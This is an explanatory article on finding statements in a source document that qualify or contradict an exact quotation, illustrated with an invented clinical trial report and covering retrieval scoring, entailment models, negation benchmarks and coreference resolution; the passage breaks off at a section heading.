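# Searching a source document for statements that qualify or contradict a quoted claim

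## What the search looks for, and how an accurate quotation can mislead

A quotation can match its source word for word and still leave a reader with a false belief when another sentence in the same document limits the quoted one, attaches a condition to it or denies it. To find such sentences, a person or a program starts from the quoted sentence and searches the rest of the document for anything relevant to it. This kind of fact-checking uses only the document itself, so it doesn't test whether the document is right about the world.

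The inputs to the search are the quoted claim, which is the proposition the excerpt states; the complete source document, including its tables, notes and appendices; and the conclusion someone draws from the quotation. The conclusion is included because the same sentence can support one conclusion but mislead when used to support another. The output is a list of the statements that change how a reader should take the quoted claim, with the location of each. A statement contradicts the claim if the two cannot both be true, and qualifies it if it limits the claim's scope, conditions, strength or certainty without denying it.

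### An invented trial report

In an invented example, someone quotes sentence 12 of a 500-sentence clinical trial report: "Treatment reduced relapse by 40%." The arithmetic is correct. Within six months, 30 of 200 treated patients (15%) and 50 of 200 untreated patients (25%) relapsed, and 15 is 40% less than 25.

Three sentences later, sentence 15 reads, "Although fewer treated patients relapsed by six months, the difference had disappeared by month twelve." Sentence 310 reads, "This benefit was not seen in older patients." Table 3 gives the six-month relapses by age; the percentages and the row of totals are added here.

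| Age | Relapses, treated | Relapses, untreated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 12 of 120 (10%) | 32 of 120 (26.7%) | 62.5% |
| 65 or over | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | none |
| All patients | 30 of 200 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 40% |

According to a note to Table 3, the table excludes 60 patients who stopped treatment in the first month. Its totals, 200 and 200, are the same ones used for sentence 12, so the 40% excludes those patients too. Presumably all 60 were in the treated group, since untreated patients had no treatment to stop, and people who stop a treatment within weeks may well be the ones it suited least.

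Suppose a doctor sees only sentence 12 and concludes that a 70-year-old patient should take the treatment to avoid a relapse over the coming year. Sentence 15 weakens the conclusion about the coming year, and sentence 310 weakens its application to a 70-year-old. If the doctor had instead concluded that the treatment lowers relapse for the first six months in patients under 65, neither sentence would weaken that conclusion, and the table would strengthen it, with a figure of 62.5% rather than 40%. The note about the 60 missing patients matters to both conclusions.

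This also helps settle how much difference a statement must make to be listed. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a paper on extracting checkable claims from longer texts, treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim from true to false, or from false to true. Sentence 310 meets that standard when the claim is the doctor's conclusion, but not when the claim is sentence 12 alone, because the 40% average stays true after sentence 310 is added.

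### Kinds of statement sought

Several kinds of statement can make an accurate quotation misleading when they are left out. The examples below, also invented, all bear on the quoted claim "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries", and each could appear elsewhere in the same engineering report.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Outright denial | "No vehicle over 30 tonnes can cross the bridge safely." |
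| Exception | "The eastern span is weaker and can bear only 18 tonnes." |
| Narrower population or period | "The engineers tested only lorries with five or more axles." |
| Condition | "This holds as long as crews clear the drains each autumn." |
| Lowered certainty | "The estimate rests on one load test and may be too high." |
| Attribution to someone else | "The 40-tonne figure is the builder's, and the inspectors did not check it." |
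| Later correction | "Correction: the limit on page 4 should read 14 tonnes." |

The denial and the correction contradict the claim. The others usually qualify it, but the distinction isn't always clear. For example, a reader who took "the bridge" to mean every span of it would call the exception a contradiction.

Exceptions and narrower populations look alike but lead to different advice. If the eastern span is weaker, the claim fails there, but if the engineers tested only lorries with five or more axles, nobody knows whether it holds for other lorries. In the trial report, sentence 310 is an exception, while the note about the 60 excluded patients narrows the population to people who stayed on treatment past the first month.

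Attribution differs from the others because it doesn't change the content of the claim. The bridge may well carry 40 tonnes, but anyone who quotes the sentence as the inspectors' finding credits them with a claim they never vouched for.

### Entailment judgements, retrieval, recall and precision

Programs that do the search rely on a few ideas from natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language.

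An entailment judgement, also called natural language inference or NLI, determines whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The counts of 30 in 200 and 50 in 200 imply that relapse was 40% lower among the treated patients. A sentence stating that relapse was equally common in both groups at six months would contradict sentence 12. Strictly speaking, sentence 310 leaves sentence 12 open, because relapse can be 40% lower on average across all 400 patients even when the whole effect is in those under 65, as Table 3 shows. A program that reports only contradictions would therefore omit sentence 310, which the doctor most needed to see.

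Retrieval means scoring the parts of a document by how well they match a query and keeping those that score highest. Candidates are the sentences, table cells and notes that a search picks out, by retrieval or any other method. They still need closer judgement to determine whether they matter.

Recall is the share of the relevant statements in the document that the search finds, and precision is the share of the returned statements that are relevant. Suppose four places in the trial report matter to the doctor: sentence 15, sentence 310, the older patients' row of Table 3 and the note beneath the table. A search that returns ten statements, including sentences 15 and 310 but not the other two, has a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%. A search that returns only sentence 15 has perfect precision but a recall of 25%, and the doctor would still not know about the older patients.

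Research on citations uses "recall" and "precision" differently. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four commercial search engines that write their own answers. They reported that citations fully supported 51.5% of the generated sentences (citation recall) and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Neither number measures how many of a document's qualifying statements a search found.

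### How often accurate quotations mislead

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives a direct count for quoted answers. It dates from the GPT-4 period, so its rates are out of date, but its design shows well where an exact quotation can go wrong. The researchers took 480 questions from four sources: real Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and health questions from consumers. Seven systems answered them, with outputs ranging from a plain list of source snippets to free prose with citations added afterwards.

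In one of the seven, GPT-4 built its answers from word-for-word quotations. The researchers ran it ten times per question and kept the answer with the fewest unquoted words. In the selected answers, an average of 82% of the words were quoted, and the average quotation was 14.5 words long. A string-matching program then matched each quotation to its source.

Thirty-one paid annotators judged the citations. For each one, they decided whether the source supported at least one claim in the sentence by asking whether it would be correct to write "According to the source" in front of it. Their guidelines stated that every quotation was exact but warned that it might still be out of context. In the guidelines' example, the question is about the main mineral in lithium batteries. The answer quotes a sentence on isolating lithium metal by electrolysis, followed by "These uses consume more than three-quarters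 of lithium production." Together, the quotations suggest that electrolysis uses most of the world's lithium, but in the source "these uses" referred to glass, ceramics, grease, batteries and similar uses.

The annotators flagged 16 of 1,466 quoted citations as failures. Worledge and colleagues reviewed the 16 and attributed 13 to annotator error. The other three were quotations taken out of context. Their main tabulation reports these as three failures in 1,383 sampled citations, a rate of about 0.2%. When GPT-4 instead condensed and reworded the quoted material, 23 of 998 citations failed, only one of them because of lost context. In eight, the source only shared keywords with the sentence, and in the remaining 14 it was on topic but made a broader claim than the answer did.

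The difference arises because a keyword match or a mismatch in specificity requires a gap between the wording of the answer and the wording of the source. A verbatim quotation has no such gap, so any remaining problem lies outside the quoted words. In one case from the paper, the answer to a question about property under India's constitution was the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The quotation came from a multiple-choice exercise, where it was one of the statements pupils had to mark as correct or incorrect. The statement may be true, but the exercise didn't present it as fact, so this is an attribution failure of the kind in the table above.

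The 0.2% figure probably underestimates how often accurate quotations mislead. Annotators saw a snippet of about 1,000 characters, perhaps eight sentences, from each source, and under the guidelines they did not have to open any website. In the trial report, a snippet around sentence 12 would probably include sentence 15 but could not include sentence 310 or Table 3, so an annotator would have accepted the quotation as sound for older patients. Many of the questions also asked for a single fact, such as which actress played a character's mother. There is little to qualify in such an answer, while research findings and legal rules tend to come with more conditions.

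Work on summaries gives a much higher figure. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, made by 16 systems that only copied out sentences or parts of sentences. Annotators found at least one of five problems in 484 of the summaries, or 30.3%. Most of these involved words separated from the text they depended on: a "he" or a "that" with nothing clear to refer back to (247 summaries), or a "but" without the sentence it answered (171). These problems come from taking passages out of an article and joining them together, so the 30% rate doesn't carry over to a single, self-contained quotation.

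Another of the five problems is closer to what happens with an accurate quotation. In 79 summaries (4.9%), both annotators reported being misled in some other way, typically by the selection itself, even though the source entailed what the summary contained. One selection could lead readers to believe that a group of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. Another 70 summaries misled only one annotator, even after each had seen the other's answer, so the label involves a good deal of judgement. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried two automatic checks based on entailment, but the correlation between the checks' scores and the "misleading" label never rose above 0.06, about what chance would produce. This would be expected if the summaries mislead by what they leave out, since an entailment check compares the source only with what the summary contains.

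A related problem occurs in newspaper headlines. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) labelled 1,600 quotations in Korean headlines and found that 814 changed the speaker's meaning. They excluded every headline quotation that matched the article word for word, so their data concern distorted wording rather than accurate quotation.

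### Why a judge who sees only excerpts cannot notice the omission

AI systems are now often in the same position as the annotators with their snippets. When several models split a question, one may read the document and pass on an excerpt, and a second may use the excerpt to answer its part of the question. A third model, or a person, then judges the answer without opening the source.

A second trial report could contain the same sentence 12 but show the 40% reduction in every age group, lasting the full twelve months. A model that quotes sentence 12 from either report gives the judge the same five words. The doctor's conclusion about the 70-year-old is reasonable given the second report and wrong given the first, but the judge has no basis for different verdicts. A more capable judge might lower its confidence because trials often have weaker results in some subgroup, but it would have to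 do so equally for both reports.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a verbatim quotation attached to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of those claims. The gap was mostly due to quoting too little. When the researchers had a model search the guideline sections for the missing support, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

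Taking a quotation out of context is a different fault, and the set-up had almost no means of catching it. The judge, itself a language model, received the question, the claim and the quotations, "and nothing else". Within those limits, its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across all fourteen models, it returned a verdict of "contradicted" for just 2 of 7,049 claims that carried an exact quotation. The answering models had picked the quotations to back their own answers, so this low count is not evidence that the guidelines contain almost nothing against the claims. The later search did have whole guideline sections to work with, but its instructions were to find evidence that substantiated the claim, and no step looked for evidence against it.

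Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for what they call scope inflation, for instance when a model quotes advice about diabetic patients and applies it to everybody. A judge can spot this by comparing the claim with the quotation. But in sentence 12 of the trial report, the quotation itself is broader than the findings behind it, so a claim that repeats it faithfully will pass this comparison.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), an early paper on training models to quote their evidence, already acknowledged that the method does not rule out cherry-picked quotations. It suggested that an adversary could help expose them by supplying further quotations.

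## Retrieving candidates with the quoted claim as the query

The most direct way to find what an excerpt leaves out is claim-conditioned retrieval, which uses the quoted claim as a query to search the source document. Nearly all of its techniques come from web search, where users want text that matches the query. Most of the difficulties arise because someone checking a quotation wants text on the same subject that contradicts or narrows the claim.

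### From document to shortlist

The program first splits the document into units, usually sentences. A qualification often takes up only one sentence, and if the unit were a ten-sentence paragraph, the other nine would dilute its score. However, a sentence may not make its subject clear when it stands alone. For example, "this benefit" in sentence 310 of the trial report names neither relapse nor the treatment. The next section addresses this problem. Table rows and notes also become units, preferably with the table's title and column headings copied into each one.

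Next, the program turns the claim into one or more queries, the simplest being the claim's own wording. It scores every unit against each query and keeps the k highest-scoring units. With k set to 10, a judge would read 2% of the 500-sentence trial report. Any unit ranked eleventh or lower would be lost, because no later step can recover it. A larger k lowers the risk of losing a relevant unit but gives the judge more to read.

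### Three ways to score a unit

The oldest method counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In BM25, the standard formula, the weight of a word is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of units and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose "treatment" occurs in 250 of the trial report's 500 sentences, "relapse" in 50, "reduced" in 20 and "40%" in 4. Their weights are 0.7, 2.3, 3.2 and 4.7. The table shows the total weight of the words each unit shares with sentence 12, "Treatment reduced relapse by 40%." The totals leave out "by" and BM25's adjustments for sentence length and repeated words, and they count "relapsed" as "relapse". The first row is a new sentence, invented for the trial report's conclusion.

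| Unit | Words shared with the claim | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Treatment reduced relapse by 40% and was well tolerated." | treatment, reduced, relapse, 40% | 10.9 |
| Sentence 15 (difference gone by month twelve) | relapse | 2.3 |
| Note to Table 3 (60 patients who stopped treatment) | treatment | 0.7 |
| Sentence 310 (no benefit in older patients) | none | 0 |

The restatement easily scores highest but tells the doctor nothing new. Sentence 15 scores the same as every other sentence that mentions relapse but has nothing else in common with the claim, and sentence 310 scores the same as the page numbers.

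Embedding models let a program compare text by approximate meaning instead of by shared words. The model turns each unit into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and the program compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sentence 15 should do better with this method, since "fewer treated patients relapsed" and "reduced relapse" mean nearly the same thing even though they share only one word. Sentence 310 might gain a little from "benefit" and "patients", but so would many other sentences in a medical report, and sentence 15, the restatement, would still rank first.

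The third method, a cross-encoder, takes the claim and the unit together as a single input, so it can compare "reduced" in one directly with "disappeared" in the other. An embedding model compresses each sentence into a vector separately, before any comparison. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, found a cross-encoder at least 200 times slower than comparing vectors. That makes it too slow for a first pass over millions of web pages, but the trial report needs only 500 runs. A bigger worry is that most cross-encoders were trained to recognise passages that answer a query, and "This benefit was not seen in older patients" isn't an answer to "Treatment reduced relapse by 40%."

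### Why restatements come first

A trial report usually gives its main result in the abstract, results, discussion and conclusion. If restatements of the 40% reduction take eight of the ten places on a shortlist, only two are left for other sentences.

Xu and colleagues argue that cosine similarity can't avoid this. Similarity is roughly transitive, meaning that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C. Contradiction isn't, since a claim and its paraphrase both contradict the same opposing sentence but don't contradict each other. A model that places contradicting sentences close together will therefore place paraphrases close together too, and a program that uses only distance can't distinguish contradictions from paraphrases.

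Their tests used passages from two question-answering collections, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage. One paraphrase served as the query, and the three contradictions were the right answers. Four ordinary embedding models, without extra training, scored between 0.587 and 0.605 on NDCG@10, which gives more credit for right answers near the top of the list and reaches 1 when they all come first.

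Those scores are close to 0.618, the NDCG@10 that results when the two remaining paraphrases rank first and second and the three contradictions take the next three places. So the models had probably found the contradictions and ranked them just below the paraphrases. This does little harm when there are only two paraphrases, but a dozen would push every contradiction out of the top ten.

The remedy in *SparseCL* is a second embedding model, trained so that a passage and its contradiction differ in only a few of their coordinates. The intuition is that a contradiction keeps most of a sentence's content and changes one or two things. A formula called Hoyer sparsity measures how concentrated the difference between two embeddings h₁ and h₂ is:

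Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of coordinates, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of the difference vector. With four coordinates, the difference (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 and the difference (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, although both have length 2. Before training, the median score was 0.211 for both contradictions and paraphrases. After training, it was 0.632 for contradictions and 0.281 for paraphrases.

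The program then ranks passages by a combined score:

F(p₁, p₂) = cos(E(p₁), E(p₂)) + α · Hoyer(Eₛ(p₁), Eₛ(p₂))

E is an ordinary embedding model, which keeps the search on topic, and Eₛ is the specially trained one. The weight α is tuned on a validation set. With the embedding model GTE as E, and Eₛ trained from the same model, the score rose from 0.603 to 0.953 on MS MARCO and from 0.597 to 0.977 on HotpotQA. On a collection of real debate arguments, where the task was to find the best counter-argument, it rose only from 0.725 to 0.797. That collection had few paraphrases to compete with the counter-arguments. When Xu and colleagues added some, the score of a fine-tuned cosine model fell from 0.471 with one version of each argument present to 0.228 with three. With the sparsity term, the same model's score fell only from 0.619 to 0.615.

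The large gains depend on contradictions that GPT-4 was prompted to write for both training and testing, and these tend to be crude. One describes ice hockey as a non-contact sport in which players kick a soft leather ball across grass. Sentence 310 adds an age group that the quoted claim doesn't mention but reverses nothing in the claim, and there is no particular reason to expect the sparsity term to detect this.

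### Tests with negation

The simplest way to make a passage disagree with a claim is to add a negation or an exception. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) built a test from 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in little besides such a change. In one passage of a pair, cheap steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada"; in the other, it replaced nickel there too. For each pair, paid workers wrote one query that only the first passage answers and one that only the second answers. They could not use any word that appeared in just one of the passages.

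A retrieval model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Most models did much worse because they ranked the same passage first for both queries, which is always wrong for one of them. Three people who tried ten pairs each made no mistakes.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the tests and added newer models. The table gives some of their results.

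| Method | Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Embeddings | multi-qa-mpnet-base | 11.1% |
| Embeddings | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Embeddings | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Cross-encoder | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model asked to order the passages | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model asked to order the passages | o3-mini | 77.3% |

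Word matching scores so low largely because of the rule about words. Among the other methods, those that process the query and passage together do better. GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models, and current ones would probably score higher.

Training on NevIR's own examples raised an embedding model's score to about 50% but lowered its score on ordinary web queries, to 0.06 in one run. A version chosen to do well on both tests scored 0.20 on the web queries and about one point lower on NevIR. Of the four types of model that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only the cross-encoder also improved on a second negation test, in which the query itself excludes something ("flowers besides tulips").

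*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer retrievers with NevIR's passages put back among the other search results. The baseline merged word matching with two kinds of learned retrieval, one of them a recent embedding model, and ranked 10.8% of pairs correctly. Rescoring its top 20 results raised this to 43.4% with a cross-encoder and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model.

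Bian and colleagues also show that a ranker can order a pair correctly and still rank the right passage too low to be retrieved. A ranker they trained only on the pairs put the right passage first in the pair slightly more often than the baseline did (56.6% of queries against 52.3%), but that passage's average rank fell from 4 to 92. A search with k set to 10 would miss a passage at rank 92.

The other paper, *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to rewrite documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims. The resulting benchmark has 63,372 pairs of original and rewritten documents. Where the rewrite changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5, did so in 58.1% and 56.3%, not far from chance.

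Abrishamchian and colleagues consider this a strength of BM25 because it separates the two versions. For someone checking a quotation, it looks more like a weakness, because BM25 usually ranks the contradicting version lower. BM25 only counts words and can't recognize negation, so it presumably ranks that version lower because the rewrite removed a word that the query contained or made the document slightly longer.

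An embedding model's failure to detect negation is less harmful at this stage than the NevIR scores might lead one to expect. If the model can't distinguish "reduced relapse" from "did not reduce relapse", it will give both a high score, so denials of the quoted claim will reach the shortlist along with restatements, and a later step can separate them. The search is more likely to miss statements like sentence 310 and the note to Table 3, because they neither restate the claim nor deny it.

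### Asking for the opposite

A natural response is to search for the opposite of the claim as well. Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tested this in *Contradiction to Consensus*, but for fact-checking against outside sources, so their results apply only indirectly to searching a single document. A Mistral model negated each claim. The program searched Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of medical abstracts) and Google with both versions and selected the sentences most similar to each. It then discarded the sentences that both searches returned and ranked the rest by similarity to the original claim. A language model judged the claim from the top few sentences.

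Biswas and Uzuner tested five language models on four sets of claims with each of the three sources, for 60 comparisons in total. Adding the negated query raised accuracy in 44 of them, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in one. The remaining comparison shows a drop from 43% to 23%, but this is probably a misprint, because the figures are identical to those for the same model on another dataset. Most of the gains were small. One of the larger ones was from 55.0% to 60.7%, for Llama 70B with Google on scientific claims. One of the larger losses was from 37.9% to 34.0%, for Llama 405B with Wikipedia on political and social claims.

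Negation may explain little of these gains. The paper gives two examples of its negated claims, but neither negates the original. "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" is changed to say that a surplus decreases it, and both could be true. "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" is changed to say that 95% is not, which is the same claim. Perhaps any rewording would have helped by retrieving different sentences. A comparison with plain paraphrases could settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

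Two other steps would be unwise when searching a single document. Discarding the sentences that both queries return removes those most clearly on the subject, which could easily include sentence 15. Ranking the remaining sentences by similarity to the original claim then favors restatements again.

Newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the query, so a search can also specify statements that reject the claim. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave such instructions to three models and measured the share of returned arguments that were on the right topic but the wrong side. The share was 39.7% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and adding a cross-encoder from the same family after it reduced this only to 38.5%.

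Fine-tuning reduced the error to 2%, but on another set of claims it raised the rate at which the model returned arguments on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse", in which the model gave more weight to the word "rejecting" and less to what the argument was supposed to reject. In the trial report, such a model might return every sentence with a negative tone, including complaints about recruitment.

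Query variants did worst in *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for finding medical abstracts that contradict a given sentence. The development collection had 5,183 abstracts and 64 claims that at least one of them contradicted. One version of the system turned each claim into 25 negative queries, such as "no effect of" followed by the claim, and ran them through an embedding model. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.023. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer, so a system that always ranked its first right answer second would score 0.5.

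A much simpler version scored 0.750. It retrieved 1,000 abstracts with BM25, kept only the sentences containing one of 23 negation phrases used in clinical notes, and ran an entailment model on those.

When Sahoo and colleagues ran the embedding model with a single query and the same phrase filter, it scored 0.766, slightly better than BM25. This undercuts their explanation that the embeddings are at fault because they place a statement and its negation close together. The 25-query version had no such filter, and it ranked its results with an improvised formula that penalized any sign of agreement with the claim. They concede that this probably suppressed good answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the filter helps, but very weak evidence on whether using 25 queries was a mistake.

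In the trial report, the filter would probably keep sentence 15, "The difference had disappeared by month twelve," from reaching the entailment model because the sentence contains no negation phrase. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses partial support and effects confined to a subgroup, and sentence 310 describes a subgroup effect.

In the official evaluation at TREC, a yearly competition for search systems, the collection was the whole of PubMed, about 30 million documents. The system's recall on contradictions was 6.7% under the strict standard, as judged by human assessors. Three of the eight systems they assessed found no contradictions. Searching one report is far easier, but a score of 0.750 on a small test collection does not guarantee good results elsewhere.

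### Separate queries for population, period, exclusions and certainty

It makes more sense to ask about the things a qualification might restrict than to search for the claim's opposite, because most of the statements in the trial report that matter to the doctor don't oppose the claim. The doctor's conclusion is about a 70-year-old patient over the coming year, and sentence 12 mentions neither that age nor that period, so both are worth asking about.

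| Query | What it should find | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Treatment did not reduce relapse" | Sentence 310, perhaps | They share only the word "not" |
| "Results in older and younger patients" | Sentence 310 and the rows of Table 3 | "Older", "patients" and the ages |
| "Relapse at six months and twelve months" | Sentence 15 | "Relapsed", "six months" and "twelve" |
| "Patients excluded or who stopped treatment" | The note to Table 3 | Nearly the same words |
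| "Limitations and uncertainty of the result" | None of the four | Other reports may have hedges to find |

Even plain word matching would work reasonably well with these queries. Sentence 310 scored zero against the claim, but it shares two words with the query about age, and "older" is probably rare in the report.

The weakness is that somebody has to think of the right questions. Age and follow-up period are obvious ones for a clinical trial, but one qualification in the bridge report from the previous section concerned the number of axles on the test lorries, which few people would think to ask about. A language model could write the queries from the claim and the conclusion, but those would be guesses too.

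How the program merges the results matters as much as the queries do. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a unit 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in and adds up the points. Suppose the program runs six queries, the five above and the claim itself. Sentence 310 comes first for the query about age and appears in no other list, so it gets 1/61, or 0.016 points. A bland restatement that comes twentieth in all six lists gets 6/80, or 0.075. A qualification is often highly relevant to only one query, so fusion can rank it below units that are somewhat relevant to all of them. Taking the top two or three units from each list avoids this.

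Another option is to lower the rank of restatements directly. *E-SENS* (2026) takes a similar approach to queries that exclude something. It splits the query into parts and penalises passages that match the excluded part, without changing the embeddings. A program could use the quoted claim as the excluded part. But sentence 15 also resembles the claim, because it begins with the concession that fewer treated patients relapsed, so a heavy penalty would lower its rank too.

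### Scoring every sentence with an entailment model

All of these methods rank units by how well they match a query, and a later step checks whether the units agree or disagree with the claim. A program can also start with that check. It pairs the quoted claim with each sentence, and an entailment model gives each pair three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The program keeps the sentences with the highest probability of contradiction.

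Entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences, and earlier ones could take in only a few hundred words. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) split long documents into segments, scored each one and combined the strongest signals into a verdict. This was partly to get around the input limit, which matters much less with today's models. Segmenting still helped in early tests by Sahoo and colleagues (2026), where checking one sentence at a time made contradiction detection 4.8 times better than giving the entailment model a whole abstract.

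The program should use the probabilities only to rank sentences, because keeping only the pairs labelled "contradiction" would lose sentence 310. That sentence may still get a higher probability of contradiction than one about recruitment or funding, which could be enough to put it on the shortlist.

### Sulc's pipeline: attention as the filter

*A Straightforward Pipeline for Targeted Entailment and Contradiction Detection* (Sulc, 2025) describes a way to find the sentences in a document that support or contradict a given sentence from it. Sulc argues that running an entailment model on every sentence is too slow, and proposes a filter based on attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens (words or parts of words) as it processes each token. The model assigns each of those other tokens a weight, and a large weight suggests a connection.

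The pipeline runs the whole document through a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and takes the attention weights from its last layer. It then averages them for each pair of sentences:

saliency(i, j) = the sum of attention(k, l) over every token k in sentence i and every token l in sentence j, divided by (the number of tokens in i × the number of tokens in j)

Candidate sentences whose saliency for the target sentence is above a threshold go to the entailment model. The model checks each one twice, once for whether the candidate implies the target and once for whether the target contradicts the candidate. The output is the set of candidates that pass both the saliency filter and the entailment check.

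Sulc's argument about speed is wrong because comparing one target with every other sentence takes a number of comparisons that grows linearly with the number of sentences, not quadratically, or O(n²), as Sulc claims. A 500-sentence document needs 499 comparisons, or 998 runs of the entailment model to check both directions. The quadratic figure applies to comparing all sentences with each other, which would take 124,750 comparisons and isn't needed here. The attention filter, however, is quadratic in the number of tokens. If each sentence has 25 tokens, the document has 12,500, and the model produces a table of about 156 million weights for every attention head in the layer, half of them zero.

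A more serious problem is that those zeros exclude every sentence after the target. Qwen3 is a causal model, so a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the usual notation, attention(k, l) is the weight that token k gives to token l, so it is zero whenever l comes later. The paper selects candidates by saliency(target, j), which must therefore be zero whenever sentence j comes after the target. If the target were sentence 12, only sentences 1 to 11 could pass, and sentences 15 and 310 could not, no matter how low the threshold was.

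The formula read this way can't have produced the paper's results. All three contradictions the paper reports come after the target, and in two of the three texts the target is the first sentence, so it has no earlier sentence to attend to. Sulc must have read the weights from the later sentence back to the target, or in both directions. Reading them only from later sentences back to the target would miss every qualification that comes before the quoted claim, so a program should take the larger of saliency(target, j) and saliency(j, target).

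Even then, a single threshold would be biased against distant sentences. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so their average falls as the number of tokens it can attend to grows. At 25 tokens per sentence, a token at the end of sentence 15 can attend to 375 tokens, with an average weight of about 0.0027. At the end of sentence 310, the number is 7,750 and the average is about 0.00013, roughly twenty times lower. The filter would therefore favour sentence 15 even if both sentences were equally relevant to sentence 12.

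The paper's examples, which have four, six and five sentences, are too short to show this. The paper includes no benchmark and doesn't compare its method with running the entailment model on every sentence. The contradictions that passed the filter had saliencies of 0.1288, 0.0768 and 0.0008, so a threshold that suited the first text would have removed the contradiction found in the third.

Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. "The sun is a planet" does contradict "The sun is a star", but in the third text the target claim is that several pilot programmes saved up to 60% on lighting after switching to LEDs, and the supposed contradiction is that some cities later gave up LEDs. Both can be true. The second sentence is still useful to find because it would change what a city council concludes from the 60% figure, but an entailment model that labels it a contradiction is wrong about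 how it relates to the claim.

The filter isn't worth using for one claim in one document. A small model can easily handle all 998 entailment runs, since each input is only a sentence or two, and running them all tests sentence 310 as well as sentence 15.

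## Linking later references back to the quoted claim

An entailment model that is given only sentence 310, "This benefit was not seen in older patients," can't determine which benefit the sentence refers to. Writers seldom repeat a result in full. After stating that treatment reduced relapse by 40%, they may refer to the result as "the reduction", "this benefit" or "it", and anyone reading from the beginning will follow. Similarly, contracts define a term once and then use only the term, and tables use markers to refer to their notes. A sentence can therefore be about the quoted claim without sharing any noun, verb or adjective with it.

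### What a later expression can refer to

Two expressions are coreferent if they refer to the same thing, and coreference resolution is the task of finding and grouping such expressions in a text. It is easiest when the expressions refer to an entity, such as a person or a substance. If the trial report names a drug, "the drug" in a later sentence probably means that one. Shared words often help too. *End-to-End Neural Discourse Deixis Resolution in Dialogue* (Li and Ng, 2022) gives the example of "President Biden", "Joe Biden" and "the president", which a program can group largely by matching words.

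"The reduction" refers to an event or result. Sentence 12 expresses it with a verb, "reduced", so there is no earlier noun to match. "This" or "that finding" can refer to a whole proposition. In "This surprised the investigators", "this" means that treatment had reduced relapse by 40%. *The CODI-CRAC 2022 Shared Task on Anaphora, Bridging, and Discourse Deixis* (Yu, Khosla and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between referring to an event and referring to a fact with a passage about Alice and the White Rabbit. There is nothing very remarkable "in that", where "that" is the event of the Rabbit running past. Later Alice thinks she ought to have wondered "at this", where "this" is the fact that the Rabbit could talk.

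Linguists call reference to a proposition discourse deixis, because the expression points to part of the discourse rather than to an object. Li and Ng also include reference to events. The expression is often a noun such as "finding", "problem" or "benefit". Linguists call these shell nouns, because the surrounding text has to supply their content. Such a noun can narrow the possible referents more than a bare "this", which excludes almost none, as "benefit" does by excluding side effects.

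Discourse deixis is arguably harder to resolve than reference to an entity. Shared words are little help, so a program has to work with the meanings of whole clauses, and it often isn't clear which clause is meant. Suppose the sentence after sentence 15 read, "This was unexpected." "This" could refer to the early benefit, its disappearance by month twelve or both. According to Li and Ng, annotators found it so hard to agree on clauses that they marked only whole utterances in the competitions described below.

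The same pronouns also have other uses. In the conversations that Li and Ng used for development, 80% of the occurrences of "it" referred to an entity and only 5% were discourse deixis.

### Sentence 310 in four steps

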